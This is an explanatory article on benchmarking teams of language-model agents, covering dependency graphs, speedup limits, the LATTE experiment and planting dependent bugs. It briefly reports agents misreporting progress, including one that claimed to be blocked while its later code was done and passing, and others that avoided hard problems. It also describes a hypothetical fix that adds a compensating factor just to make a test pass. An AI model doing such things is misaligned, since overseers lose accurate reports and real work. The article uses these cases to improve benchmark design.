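# Designing benchmarks for teams of language-model agents: parallel work, consistent dependencies, replanning and private tests

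## Agent teams and what a benchmark of them should measure

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a file editor and a code runner, so it can act on a task and respond to the results. An agent team is several such agents working on one task. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built many systems for organising these teams, mostly to write software. They compare the systems with benchmarks, in which every team gets the same task and a grader scores what it submits.

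Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of team with a single agent on six benchmarks. The results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis to a 70.0% decline on a planning game set in Minecraft. A ranking of teams therefore means little unless we know what kind of coordination the task needs.

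### Agents, harnesses and coordination frameworks

On its own, a model takes in text and puts out text, and it keeps no memory between calls. The harness is the software around it, which supplies instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, controls how much of the history the model sees at each step, and ends the run. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent, in common shorthand, as a model plus a harness, but notes that usage varies. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. An evaluation harness is the separate software that runs a benchmark and records the grades. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a score for "an agent" is a score for the model and its harness together.

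A coordination framework is the set of rules and software that determines which agent does what, when, and what each agent sees. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the messages that agents pass, from coordination, the direction of their work. Agents can exchange many messages with very little coordination.

### The dependency graph and its frontier

When a team divides a task into subtasks, some subtasks need the results of others. A dependency graph shows this with an arrow from each subtask to those that need its result. For example, building a small text-analysis library might involve four subtasks. Subtask A is to write a tokenizer, a function that splits text into words. B is to write a keyword finder and C a sentiment scorer, both of which call the tokenizer. D is to write a pipeline that calls the keyword finder and the sentiment scorer. The graph therefore has arrows from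 A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D.

The frontier is the set of subtasks that are ready to start. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, define it formally for LATTE (Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution), a framework that they built at Princeton and elsewhere. If $V_t$ is the set of subtasks at round $t$ and $E_t$ the set of arrows, the frontier is

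$$F_t = \{v \in V_t : \text{status}(v) = \text{pending, and status}(u) = \text{done for every } (u,v) \in E_t\}.$$

At the start, the frontier of the four-part library is only A, so a second agent has nothing to do. Once A is done, the frontier is B and C. If the agent on B finishes first, the frontier is briefly empty, because C is already under way and D still needs it. Once B and C are both done, the frontier is D. No more than two agents can work at the same time, so a team of five gains nothing over a team of two unless someone finds a better way to divide the task.

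### Five ways to organise a team

In the simplest arrangement, a lead agent divides the work, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Because the leader sees the whole task, it can help keep the parts consistent, but the workers have to wait when it is slow, and its mistakes carry over into their work.

Peers can also work without a leader, choosing their own tasks and telling one another what they are doing. Two documented attempts had very different results. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler able to build the Linux kernel, in nearly 2,000 sessions and for $20,000. InfoQ (2026) reports that no agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system git forced the second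 to pick another. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, agents of equal status also claimed tasks, using a shared file with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that twenty of these agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. They forgot to release locks, and they avoided hard problems in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners and workers. The two projects differed in task and harness as well as in their locks, so comparing them does not show whether using peers is a good idea.

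A fixed pipeline gives each agent a role and a position in the sequence of work. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), the best-known example, models its pipeline on a software company. A product manager turns the request into a requirements document, an architect turns that into a design, a project manager turns the design into a task list, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. The agents publish their documents and diagrams to a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs and starts only when its inputs have arrived.

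The static graph keeps a leader and workers but adds a written plan. Before work begins, the leader lists all the subtasks and the dependencies between them, and assigns each subtask to a worker. Nobody can change the plan after that, so if a worker fails, the team cannot recover that worker's subtask.

LATTE uses the same kind of graph and lets the team revise it. The lead has up to five turns to draw a first version, which is usually small: 3.8 subtasks on average, against 8.3 when the lead has to plan everything in advance. Work then goes in rounds. In each round the software does the following:

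1. It alerts the lead to any worker that has taken no action for four rounds.
2. It computes the frontier.
3. It sends idle workers to frontier subtasks, at most one worker to each.
4. It runs all the selected agents at once and enters their changes in the graph.
5. It stops if every subtask is done.

What an agent can change depends on what it can see. A worker sees its own subtask and the ones it directly depends on. It can claim a ready subtask, mark its own as complete, and add a new subtask it discovers. The lead sees the whole graph, and only the lead can assign work, take a subtask back from a stalled worker, force a subtask closed, or order a second agent to check a finished one. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the lead as accepting or rejecting the workers' proposals, but their published protocol applies every change without an approval step. They also argue that LATTE is as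 parallel as possible, since no rule could start more workers without breaking a dependency. This guarantee is only relative to the graph, so if the lead adds a dependency that the task does not need, workers sit idle even though the guarantee still holds.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar system, available to users as an experimental feature. A lead and its teammates share a task list with dependencies, and a teammate that finishes one task picks up the next available one. The page recommends a single session for sequential work, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies.

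Kim and colleagues instead classify teams by who may talk to whom. Agents may work independently, communicate through an orchestrator, communicate directly with one another, or use a mixture of these arrangements. A static graph and LATTE are similar under this scheme because both have a lead and workers. They differ in whether the plan can change, so a benchmark can distinguish them only if changing the plan is sometimes worthwhile.

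### Parallel work, consistency and replanning

A team works in parallel when its agents work on independent subtasks at the same time. The usual measure is speedup, which *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines as $S(N) = T(1)/T(N)$, where $T(N)$ is the time $N$ agents take to complete a given task. If each part of the four-part library takes ten minutes, one agent needs 40 minutes and the best possible team needs 30, a speedup of 1.33.

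Dependency consistency means that each piece of work agrees with the current version of the pieces it relies on. Suppose that after B is finished, the agent on A changes the tokenizer to return each word with its position. The keyword finder was correct when its author wrote it, but the change breaks it.

Adaptive replanning means changing the division or order of work because of something learned during the run. For example, a LATTE worker replans when it finds the tests still failing and adds a repair subtask to the graph, but not when it claims the next ready subtask, since that follows the existing plan.

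A team can have some of these properties without the others. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes work that is fast but inconsistent. Two workers change a service that reads prices from a database, working at the same time without waiting for each other. One adds a cache, a store of recent answers, and alters the existing update function so that it clears the cached price. The other, who hasn't seen that change, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each patch works alone, and the two merge without a textual conflict. But when a bulk update cuts a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning the cached price of 100.

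Now suppose that the agents building the four-part library take strict turns, each reading the finished code before it starts. The parts fit together, but the job takes 40 minutes, as long as a single agent would take. Cursor's twenty agents ended up in roughly this position, although their locks controlled access to the task list, not the code.

In the last case, the dataset has unhelpful column names. The lead decides that the third column records whether an employee has left the company, and puts this in a settings file. Three workers import the file and analyse the data in parallel. One notices that the column holds hundreds of different values, too many for a yes-or-no record. If nobody revises the plan, the team still finishes quickly and with consistent scripts, but its report is about the wrong column.

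Experimenters can also design a study to separate these properties. In *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), agents worked on four coding tasks from a human-written plan, with replanning switched off. They worked one after another, all at once with no coordination, or in parallel but in the order the plan required. Because the plan was fixed, differences between those conditions cannot come from differences in replanning.

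### The LATTE experiment

Mieczkowski and colleagues built three tasks to compare the five structures. In the first, a team explores a simulated personnel dataset with opaque column names and reports what it finds. In the second, it repairs a signal-processing library in which the researchers planted eight bugs. In the third, it extends a text-processing library by completing two existing classes and writing six new modules.

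Each team had five agents, to match MetaGPT's five roles, and all five ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The number of agents writing code varied. The leader-and-workers, static-graph and LATTE teams had four, because their leads had instructions not to edit files. The leaderless team had five, and MetaGPT had one engineer plus a tester. Every team had up to 40 rounds. The researchers ran each combination of three tasks, five team structures and two models ten times, for a total of 300 trials. LATTE had the highest average accuracy.

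The tasks also differ in what a team can find out about its grade. Public tests are automatic checks that the agents may run throughout their work, so the team can use the results to replan and to decide when to stop. A private test suite is hidden from the agents, and the grader runs it on the finished work. The team then has to get its evidence from the data or from tests it writes itself, and it may stop too early.

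Mieczkowski and colleagues say they chose the tasks to stress parallelism, consistency and adaptability in different combinations. They state the properties outright only for debugging, where they name parallelism and consistency. The other entries in the table follow from their descriptions of the tasks.

| Task | Parallel work | Dependency consistency | Replanning | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
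| Exploratory data analysis | Described: several agents can follow different lines at once | Implied: all later scripts must import one shared settings file | Described: promising directions emerge only during the analysis | Private |
| Debugging | Stated: agents can diagnose independent bugs at the same time | Stated: the team can check some functions only after fixing others | Implied: the team tests, reads the output, edits and repeats | Public |
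| Library extension | Described: most new modules can proceed together | Implied: the last module joins up the rest | Little: the team knows the required functions in advance | Private |

No row isolates a single property. Library extension comes closest to leaving out replanning, since a good initial plan should remain good to the end.

### Why one score cannot locate the fault

Suppose a grader scores the three imaginary teams described earlier only by the share of tests that pass. The team with the stale price and the team with the wrong column both lose marks, and the team that took turns gets full marks. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the first two teams' faults, which are quite different, or show that the third team took turns. Recording completion time as well would identify the third team, but it still wouldn't separate the other two, and both would look efficient.

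An all-or-nothing grade is even cruder. Success on LATTE's debugging task required passing every test, so a team that repaired seven of the eight bugs failed just like a team that repaired none. The first team might have divided the work perfectly and made a mistake in only one function.

A team may fail because its agents are unable to do the work, even if they coordinate well. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scored coordination and task performance separately. In a Minecraft building task, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, scored 75.00 for coordination and 0.21 for the task. Another language model assigned the coordination score after reading the agents' plans and messages, so the score doesn't prove that their work was consistent, but it is still hard to attribute the 0.21 to poor teamwork alone.

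To find the fault, a benchmark needs either evidence from inside the run or a comparison designed for the purpose. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) uses evidence from the run. It measures clean merges, wasted work and whether agents kept to their assigned code, separately from whether the team solved the task. Xia and colleagues use a comparison. They run the same tests on each agent's patch alone and then on the merged patches, and attribute a failure to coordination only if it first appears after the merge.

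## Extending a library: building a task that rewards parallel work

In LATTE's library task, the team must extend two classes, Document and Tokenizer. Both already work, as does a file of helper functions. The six new modules are stubs, which are files with empty functions. Five handle sentiment, keywords, summaries, similarity and formatting, and the sixth is a pipeline that joins everything together.

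Mieczkowski and colleagues describe three stages: two agents can extend the two classes, five can then write the five independent modules, and one has to finish the pipeline alone. Because the team knows all of this at the start, a designer can calculate the shortest possible completion time before any team runs, and compare each team with it as well as with the other teams.

### Work, span and the best possible speedup

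The calculation uses the work, $W$, which is the total time of all the subtasks, and the span, $L$, which is the time of the longest chain of dependent subtasks. Suppose every subtask in the library takes one step and every module needs both classes. The work is then 8 steps (two classes, five modules and the pipeline). The span is 3 steps, because the longest chain runs through one class, one module and the pipeline.

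A team of $P$ agents cannot finish in less time than the span, however large it is. It also cannot finish in less than $W/P$, since $P$ agents complete at most $P$ steps of work per step. The speedup therefore has a ceiling:

$$S(P) \le \frac{W}{\max(L,\; W/P)}.$$

For the library, this gives 8/3, or 2.67, for any team of three or more. Not every such team can reach it, because workers can't split a module. Four workers finish the classes in the first step and four of the modules in the second. In the third step, one worker writes the last module while the other three wait, and the pipeline takes a fourth step. With a fifth worker, the team can write all five modules in the second step and finish in three steps.

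| Agents writing code | Fewest steps | Best speedup | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

If the subtasks take equal time, adding a fourth worker doesn't shorten the work, but adding a fifth cuts it from four steps to three. This complicates the LATTE comparison, because the teams with a lead had four agents writing code and the leaderless team had five. The leaderless team could therefore finish in fewer steps, however well the teams coordinated. In the successful trials, LATTE averaged 2.1 minutes on the library and the leaderless team 2.2, so LATTE kept up with one fewer worker. MetaGPT's single engineer wrote the files one after another, so that team could not use the parallel stage. It averaged 18.9 minutes, although its planning documents and test cycles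 also take time. The study had no single-agent condition, so we can't calculate a speedup from any of these times.

A designer can remove the advantage of the fifth worker by changing the number of modules. With $m$ independent modules in the middle stage and at least two workers, the best speedup is

$$S(P) = \frac{m+3}{2+\lceil m/P \rceil},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight modules, four workers and five workers both need four steps, and both have a best speedup of 2.75. With twenty modules the best speedups rise to 3.29 and 3.83. More modules make parallel work pay better, and eight make it pay equally for both kinds of team.

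There is also an upper limit on the time a team needs if it never leaves a worker idle while a subtask is ready. The mathematician Ronald Graham analysed such schedules in 1966. At any moment, either all $P$ workers are busy or the team is working on every ready subtask, which shortens the longest remaining chain. The total time is therefore at most $L + (W-L)/P$. For four workers on the library, that is 4.25 steps, so a team that needs seven was slowed by something other than the task's dependencies. Its workers may have sat idle while modules were ready, repeated some of the work, or spent the time on messages.

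### Amdahl's law

Studies of agent teams more often use a simpler formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. Amdahl's law divides a task into a fraction $p$ that any number of workers can share evenly and a remainder, $1-p$, during which one worker works and everyone else waits. With $N$ workers the speedup is

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

Even with unlimited workers, the speedup cannot exceed $1/(1-p)$. The limit is 2 if half of the task is serial and 20 if a twentieth is serial.

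The law is convenient because it needs only one number about the task, $p$, but one number can't describe a task that can use two agents at one stage and five at the next. In the library, if only the pipeline counts as serial, $p$ is 7/8 and the law gives a maximum speedup of 3.33 for five workers. They can't reach that, because only two of them can work on the classes. If the classes count as serial too, $p$ is 5/8 and the maximum falls to 2.00, which is less than the 2.67 that five workers can reach.

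### Twenty functions, three dependency structures

The main test of Amdahl's law on agent teams is Experiment 1 of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which Mieczkowski and colleagues published in PNAS in November 2026. Their March 2026 preprint describes the experiment in detail.

Each team had to write twenty Python functions, each in its own file. The researchers wrote the specification of every function in advance, along with tests that the agents could run at any time. They made three sets of twenty: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data, and a library for drawing vector graphics. For each set they made three versions that differed only in the dependencies:

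- In the highly parallel version, functions 1 and 2 formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent.
- In the mixed version, functions 1 to 10 formed a chain and the other ten were independent.
- In the highly serial version, functions 1 to 16 formed a chain and the other four were independent.

In the mathematics library, for example, the chain starts with a function that adds two numbers, followed by functions for safe addition, the sum of a list, the mean and the variance. Each later function calls the one before it.

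Teams had one to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Software assigned the functions before the run and always gave a whole chain to one agent. The agents therefore didn't need to negotiate who did what, and differences between the versions should come mostly from the dependencies. The researchers repeated each condition five times and calculated speedup from the average times.

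The speedups followed the order Amdahl's law predicts, with the highly parallel version gaining most and the highly serial version hardly at all. For the highly parallel version, Mieczkowski and colleagues report a typical speedup of 2.19, significantly below the law's prediction, which rises from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. Taken separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup was not significantly below the prediction. The median speedup across all three versions was 1.36, compared with 0.88 in a second experiment where agents chose their own functions.

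On the highly serial version, preassigned teams also used 5.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as a single agent, and achieved an average speedup of 1.13. Some of the extra tokens came from idle agents sending messages. In one mixed run with Gemini, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the task, and many of those congratulated a busy teammate.

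The experiment is good evidence that a task's structure limits how much a team can gain. It is weaker evidence about whether teams finished the work. Agents reported their own functions as complete and the software did not check that the tests passed, so a team whose agents gave up early would look fast.

### Why Amdahl's prediction is not a ceiling

Amdahl's prediction is not an upper bound on speedup for these graphs, although Mieczkowski and colleagues treat it as one. In the mixed version, one agent can work through the chain of ten functions while its teammates write the ten independent ones. The team finishes in ten steps and a single agent needs twenty, so the speedup is 2. Amdahl's law with $p = 0.5$ predicts only 1.67 for five agents. The right-hand column below is derived from the published graphs, assuming all functions take equal time, and is not a result of the experiment.

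| Version | Length of chain | Amdahl's law, five agents | Work and span, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Five agents can reach every figure in the right-hand column. The law gives lower figures because it assumes that the other agents wait while one does the serial part, and these tasks don't require them to wait.

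The two methods also give different predictions of how speedup grows with team size. In the mixed version, two agents are enough to reach a speedup of 2, and more agents cannot raise it further. Amdahl's law predicts a slow rise from 1.33 with two agents to 1.67 with five. A researcher who expected that rise might blame a flat curve on poor coordination, even though a third agent could not have made the task faster.

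Amdahl's law does apply exactly if the agent with the chain of $C$ functions also takes an even share of the others. That agent finishes after $C + (20-C)/N$ steps, and dividing 20 by that number gives Amdahl's formula. The experiment seems to have assigned the work this way, since the software dealt out the functions in rotation. In the Gemini run with the congratulations, the agent finishing the chain also had functions 15 and 20, which are not part of the chain. Giving one agent twelve functions would limit the team's speedup to 20/12, which is 1.67 again.

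Amdahl's prediction may therefore be a fair measure of how well agents carried out the assignment they received, but it is a poor guide to how fast the task could be done. Claude could still have lost a lot of time in the highly parallel version, despite its good result. In a benchmark of coordination frameworks, dividing the work is part of what each framework has to do. A framework could beat Amdahl's prediction just by giving the chain to one agent and everything else to the others, so the benchmark should use work and span.

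### Subtasks large enough to repay coordination

All these ceilings assume that coordination adds no overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture (2026)* proposes a correction to Amdahl's law that replaces $N$ with $NE$, where $E$ is an efficiency between 0 and 1. At an efficiency of 0.5, five agents count as two and a half, and their predicted speedup on a task with $p = 0.9$ falls from 3.57 to 2.17. The paper offers this as an order-of-magnitude guide, but it is of limited help in designing a benchmark because each framework's efficiency is roughly what the benchmark is meant to measure.

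Comparing coordination time with subtask length is more useful. Across the three LATTE tasks, the lead took an average of 14.5 seconds to draw the first graph, and a worker took 39.2 seconds to complete a subtask. If the library consisted of eight 40-second subtasks and planning took 15 seconds, a single agent would need 320 seconds and four workers would need 175, for a speedup of 1.83 instead of the 2 possible without planning time. With ten-minute subtasks and the same planning time, the speedup would be 1.99. These figures include only the initial planning, and messages and merging would further reduce the speedup for short subtasks.

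*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) varied the number of modules and kept the kind of work the same. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired programs of 4 to 32 modules with five bugs in each. In the team condition, agents repaired modules in parallel, and a coordinator tested each change separately before combining them. The single agent and the team both solved every program, and no two changes conflicted, so the two conditions can be compared only on time and cost.

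| Modules | One agent (minutes) | Team (minutes) | Speedup, instant tests | Speedup, one-minute tests | Speedup, five-minute tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 3.69 | 2.42 | 1.32 |

The team was slower than one agent at four modules but nearly four times as fast at 32. Its input cost about twice as much at every size. One likely reason it was slower at four modules is that every call to an agent begins with a fresh context, so each agent has to read the material for itself.

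Li and colleagues calculated these times by adding up the slowest agent call in each round and an assumed delay for each stage of testing, rather than timing whole runs. The last two columns therefore show what slow tests would do under that model. If the tests take five minutes, a team that would otherwise be twice as fast as a single agent on 16 modules becomes slower than the single agent. A benchmark designer who adds a slow test suite changes how much time parallel work saves, even if the dependency graph stays the same.

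### Which files belong together

The LATTE library comes with its module boundaries already drawn, so a team can do well by giving each worker a file. On a larger codebase a team also has to decide which files should go to the same agent. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, treat this as a trade-off between two costs. For a division $D$ of the files among agents, they minimise

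$$T(D) = W(D) + \alpha\, C(D).$$

$W(D)$ is the time along the longest chain when each agent does its files one at a time, so it is a kind of span, even though $W$ usually stands for work. $C(D)$ is the total strength of the dependencies between files assigned to different agents, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily this communication counts. Putting related files with one agent lowers $C$ but makes that agent's queue longer. Giving every file its own agent does the opposite.

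Their system, Co-Coder, estimates the length of each job from the size of the file's interface, and the strength of each dependency from the names that the two files share. It separates the files that many others use, and gives the top-level files that import many others to a single integrating agent. It groups the remaining files by how closely they are connected, then moves a file out of its group if working on it in parallel saves more time than the extra communication takes. An agent can start a file as soon as the files it depends on are complete.

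Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 projects with GPT-5 mini. On ten small projects, averaging 3.1 files, a single agent took 800 seconds on average. A team with one agent per file took 806 seconds and cost 44% more. The researchers attribute this to conflicting interfaces, which forced agents to rewrite code. Co-Coder took 442 seconds, making it 1.81 times as fast as the single agent, and passed more of the tests. On 18 larger projects, averaging 11.9 files, the team with one agent per file was 1.56 times as fast as the single agent but cost 60% more. Co-Coder was 2.10 times as fast and cost 35% less than the single agent.

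The team with one agent per file also lacked Co-Coder's rule about waiting for dependencies, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the grouping. The comparison still shows that frameworks can differ a great deal in how they divide files. A task with one obvious file per worker won't reveal those differences. A designer needs more files than agents, with strong connections between some files and weak ones between others. But if almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential.

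### Measuring durations

Real modules take different amounts of time to write, although assuming equal times simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose that the summariser in the LATTE library takes three steps and everything else takes one. Work rises to 10 and span to 5, so the maximum speedup is 2. Three workers can reach it, but only if one of them starts the summariser as soon as the classes are ready. If they write three of the short modules first, they finish in six steps instead of five. An uneven task therefore rewards a lead that can tell which job will be long. This is useful to test, but it is a different skill from keeping everybody busy.

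Uneven times also make it risky to estimate $p$ by counting subtasks. In Experiment 1, ten of the mixed version's twenty functions were in a chain, and the researchers set $p$ at 0.5. But the mathematics chain opens with functions as simple as adding two numbers, and an agent could put several actions into one reply. If each function in the chain took half as long as an independent one, the serial share of the time would be a third, and five agents could reach a speedup of 3. With the same count but chain functions that took twice as long as independent ones, the speedup could not exceed 1.5.

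The designer can fix this by timing each subtask. To do so, the designer gives one agent the subtask, along with correct versions of everything it depends on, and repeats the run several times. The median time is the subtask's weight when calculating work and span. Models differ in speed and in what they find difficult, so the designer should time the subtasks separately for each model in the comparison.

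Runs vary somewhat even when the estimates are good. In Experiment 1, all the agents in a round worked at once and the round ended when the slowest had replied, so the wait counted against a team even when its plan was perfect. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 3.91 seconds per round on preassigned mixed tasks and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones.

### Stating the attainable speedup with each instance

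Each instance of a task should come with its dependency graph, the measured time of each subtask, and the best speedup for every team size being compared. For a graph as small as the LATTE library's, a designer can find the best schedule by hand. For a large graph, finding the best schedule may take too much computation, but the formula from work and span gives an upper bound on the speedup, and any schedule the designer can construct gives a lower bound on the best speedup.

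These figures can change how a result is interpreted. Suppose that all subtasks take the same time, and that on the library a led team with four workers reaches a speedup of 1.8 while a leaderless team of five reaches 2.0. The leaderless team is faster, but it has achieved 75% of the speedup possible with five workers, while the led team has achieved 90% of the speedup possible with four. Someone choosing a framework for speed would care about the speedups, and someone studying coordination would care about the percentages.

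The ceiling holds only if agents have to wait for the dependencies in the graph. In Experiment 1 they had the exact specification of every function from the start, so they could write a function before the one it calls existed. In one run where agents chose their own work, a Claude agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked by function 5, but also that the code for functions 6 to 16 was written and passing its tests. Only the software's records enforced the chain. The same could happen in the LATTE library, where an agent might write the keyword module from the description of the Tokenizer while a teammate is still extending it. If a team beats the stated ceiling, the designer should first check for unnecessary arrows in the graph and incorrect subtask times.

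## Debugging a codebase: planting bugs that depend on one another

In LATTE's debugging task, the team starts with a signal-processing library that fails its public tests. The team has to find out what is wrong, whereas in the library task it knows every subtask before it starts. Mieczkowski and colleagues planted eight bugs, each in a different function. The bugs are common numerical mistakes, such as a wrong inequality or an extra 1 in the denominator of a normalisation.

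Some of these functions call others, so an agent may be unable to confirm its repair to one function until a teammate has repaired the functions which that one calls. Without these dependencies, the task would be eight small, independent repairs with a shared test suite.

### How one bug hides another

In a simple example, one function returns the mean of a list of numbers, and a second calls the first and doubles the result. Each has one test, which uses four numbers that sum to 8 and expects 2 from the first function and 4 from the second. A designer can plant one bug that makes the first function divide by 5 instead of 4, and another that makes the second multiply by 3 or by 2.5 instead of 2.

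| Mean divides by | Doubling function multiplies by | Mean returns | Doubling function returns | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Both |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Doubling |
| 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | Both |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | Doubling |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4 | Mean |

When the mean function divides by 5 and the doubling function multiplies by 3, an agent that correctly changes the 3 to a 2 gets 3.2, and its test still fails because the mean is still wrong. The agent may decide that its repair was wrong and undo it. To confirm the repair, it has to wait until the mean function is fixed or write a temporary correct version.

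When the multiplier is 2.5, the two errors cancel out. The doubling function returns the right answer and its test passes, so no agent has a reason to look at it. Once an agent repairs the mean, the doubling function returns 5 and its test fails. That agent may then blame its own correct change.

Software engineers have studied both effects for years. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) cites work by DiGiuseppe and Jones, who found that faults interfered with one another in 80% of the programs they assessed. Extra faults hardly affected how well automatic tools located the first fault, but they made the others harder to locate, and some impossible. *FLIMs* (2025) describes errors that cancel out, as in the last row of the table, so that a program with several faults still gives correct results.

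### A fix that compensates for someone else's bug

A team can also introduce a hidden bug of its own. Suppose the only planted bug is in the mean, which divides by 5. Both tests fail, and two agents take one test each. The agent on the doubling function sees 3.2 where the test expects 4, so it multiplies the result by 1.25, and its test passes. The other agent repairs the mean. Because the agents edited different functions, their changes merge without a conflict, but the doubling function now returns 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5 instead of 4.

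If the agents had repaired the mean first, the doubling test would have passed without further edits. The result depends on the order of work, even though each agent passed its own test.

Better tests catch some of these fixes. A second test on a shorter list would expose the factor of 1.25. For the numbers 3 and 5, the doubling function with the faulty mean and this factor returns 6.67 instead of 8. But an agent could instead multiply by $(n+1)/n$, where $n$ is the length of the list. The function would then pass tests at every length while the mean is wrong, and fail once someone repairs the mean.

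In LATTE's task the team can recover, because the public tests fail after the merge and somebody can remove the extra factor. The mistake uses extra time and tokens but needn't affect the accuracy score. With private tests, a team that didn't check the merged code would submit the 5.

### Eight bugs may be only two jobs

One bug can hide others, so the number of planted bugs is a poor guide to how many agents can usefully work at once. *Debugging in Parallel* (Jones, Bowring and Harrold, 2007) describes a program with four faults in which the first causes every visible failure. Developers have to fix that fault before they can see the other three.

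They measured the effect on 90 versions of Space, a European Space Agency program, each with eight faults drawn at random from 33 from its development. Their software sorted the failing tests into groups that seemed to share a cause and gave each group to a different simulated developer. After each round of repairs, it ran the tests again to check for new failures. Their faster method halved the amount of code developers had to examine along the longest path to a program that passed its tests.

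Yet the two methods they tried produced an average of only 2.08 and 1.62 jobs at a time. These averages come from a single program, include late rounds when few faults were left, and depend on how well the software grouped the failures. Still, a designer who plants eight bugs shouldn't assume there is work for eight agents, or even for LATTE's four workers. The simulation also assumed that merging repairs never causes trouble. Jones and colleagues warn that merging might introduce new bugs, as the factor of 1.25 does.

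Carlini's sixteen agents ran into the same limit when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel was effectively one test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the agents' compiler for the rest, so agents could find different failures in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding them took a further search.

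The new test arrangement gave the agents more to do in parallel without changing the bugs in their compiler. A benchmark should therefore state how many planted bugs it has and how many of them cause a visible failure at the start.

### Where the bugs come from

A designer who wants eight bugs in one library usually has to plant them, because too few real bugs occur together. *CodeWalk* (2026) builds repair tasks by grouping real bugs from the same repository. Across 270 repositories, it found only 15 groups of four bugs, and fewer than ten groups at each size from five to ten.

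Language models can plant the bugs, although they tend to choose easy ones. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. When simply told to plant a bug, the model ended up making superficial one-line changes. It produced more useful training material when told to remove substantial pieces of code or to reverse changes from the project's history. *BugPilot* (2025) instead asks an agent to add a feature, and keeps the result as a bug whenever the new code breaks an existing test. Such bugs may be more like those developers introduce by accident.

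Bugs planted at random will mostly be independent. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) studied mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted faults. Very few combinations of faults behaved unexpectedly, and the proportion fell as the number of faults in a combination grew. This is compatible with interference in 80% of programs, because a program counts towards that figure even if only a few of its combinations interfere. Dependent bugs are therefore possible in most programs, but a designer has to look for them. They are easiest to find along a chain of functions that call one another.

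### A procedure for planting them

The designer needs to know what each bug does alone and what it does in company. For a library the size of LATTE's, this is a manageable amount of work:

1. Start from a reference solution that passes every test, and note which functions call which.
2. Plant each bug alone, record which tests it breaks, and discard any bug that breaks none.
3. Plant every combination of the bugs and record which tests fail.
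4. For each combination, repair one bug at a time and record whether any failing test starts to pass.
5. Choose a set with known numbers of independent and dependent bugs, and publish the records with the task.

Eight bugs have 256 possible combinations, including the library with no bugs. A team could repair them in 40,320 different orders, but as long as each repair restores the original behaviour, every state along the way is one of those 256 combinations. Running the tests once on each combination therefore covers every order. Twenty bugs would have more than a million combinations, so the designer can run all the combinations within each group of connected functions and only a sample across groups.

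The fourth step identifies the dependencies. If repairing a bug makes a failing test pass, an agent can confirm the repair immediately. Otherwise, the agent has to wait for another repair. If a test that used to pass now fails, the repair has uncovered a hidden bug.

A common quality check would reject these dependent bugs. Wei and colleagues restore each changed file to its correct version while leaving the others faulty, and reject the whole bug unless every restored file makes at least one failing test pass. Suppose the mean and the doubling function are in separate files and both are faulty. Restoring the doubling function leaves the mean's test failing and makes no other failing test pass, whether the multiplier was 3 or 2.5. The check would therefore reject both combinations, although each bug breaks a test when planted alone. The check is sensible for a single bug spread over several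 files, but a designer who wants dependent bugs should use the second step instead.

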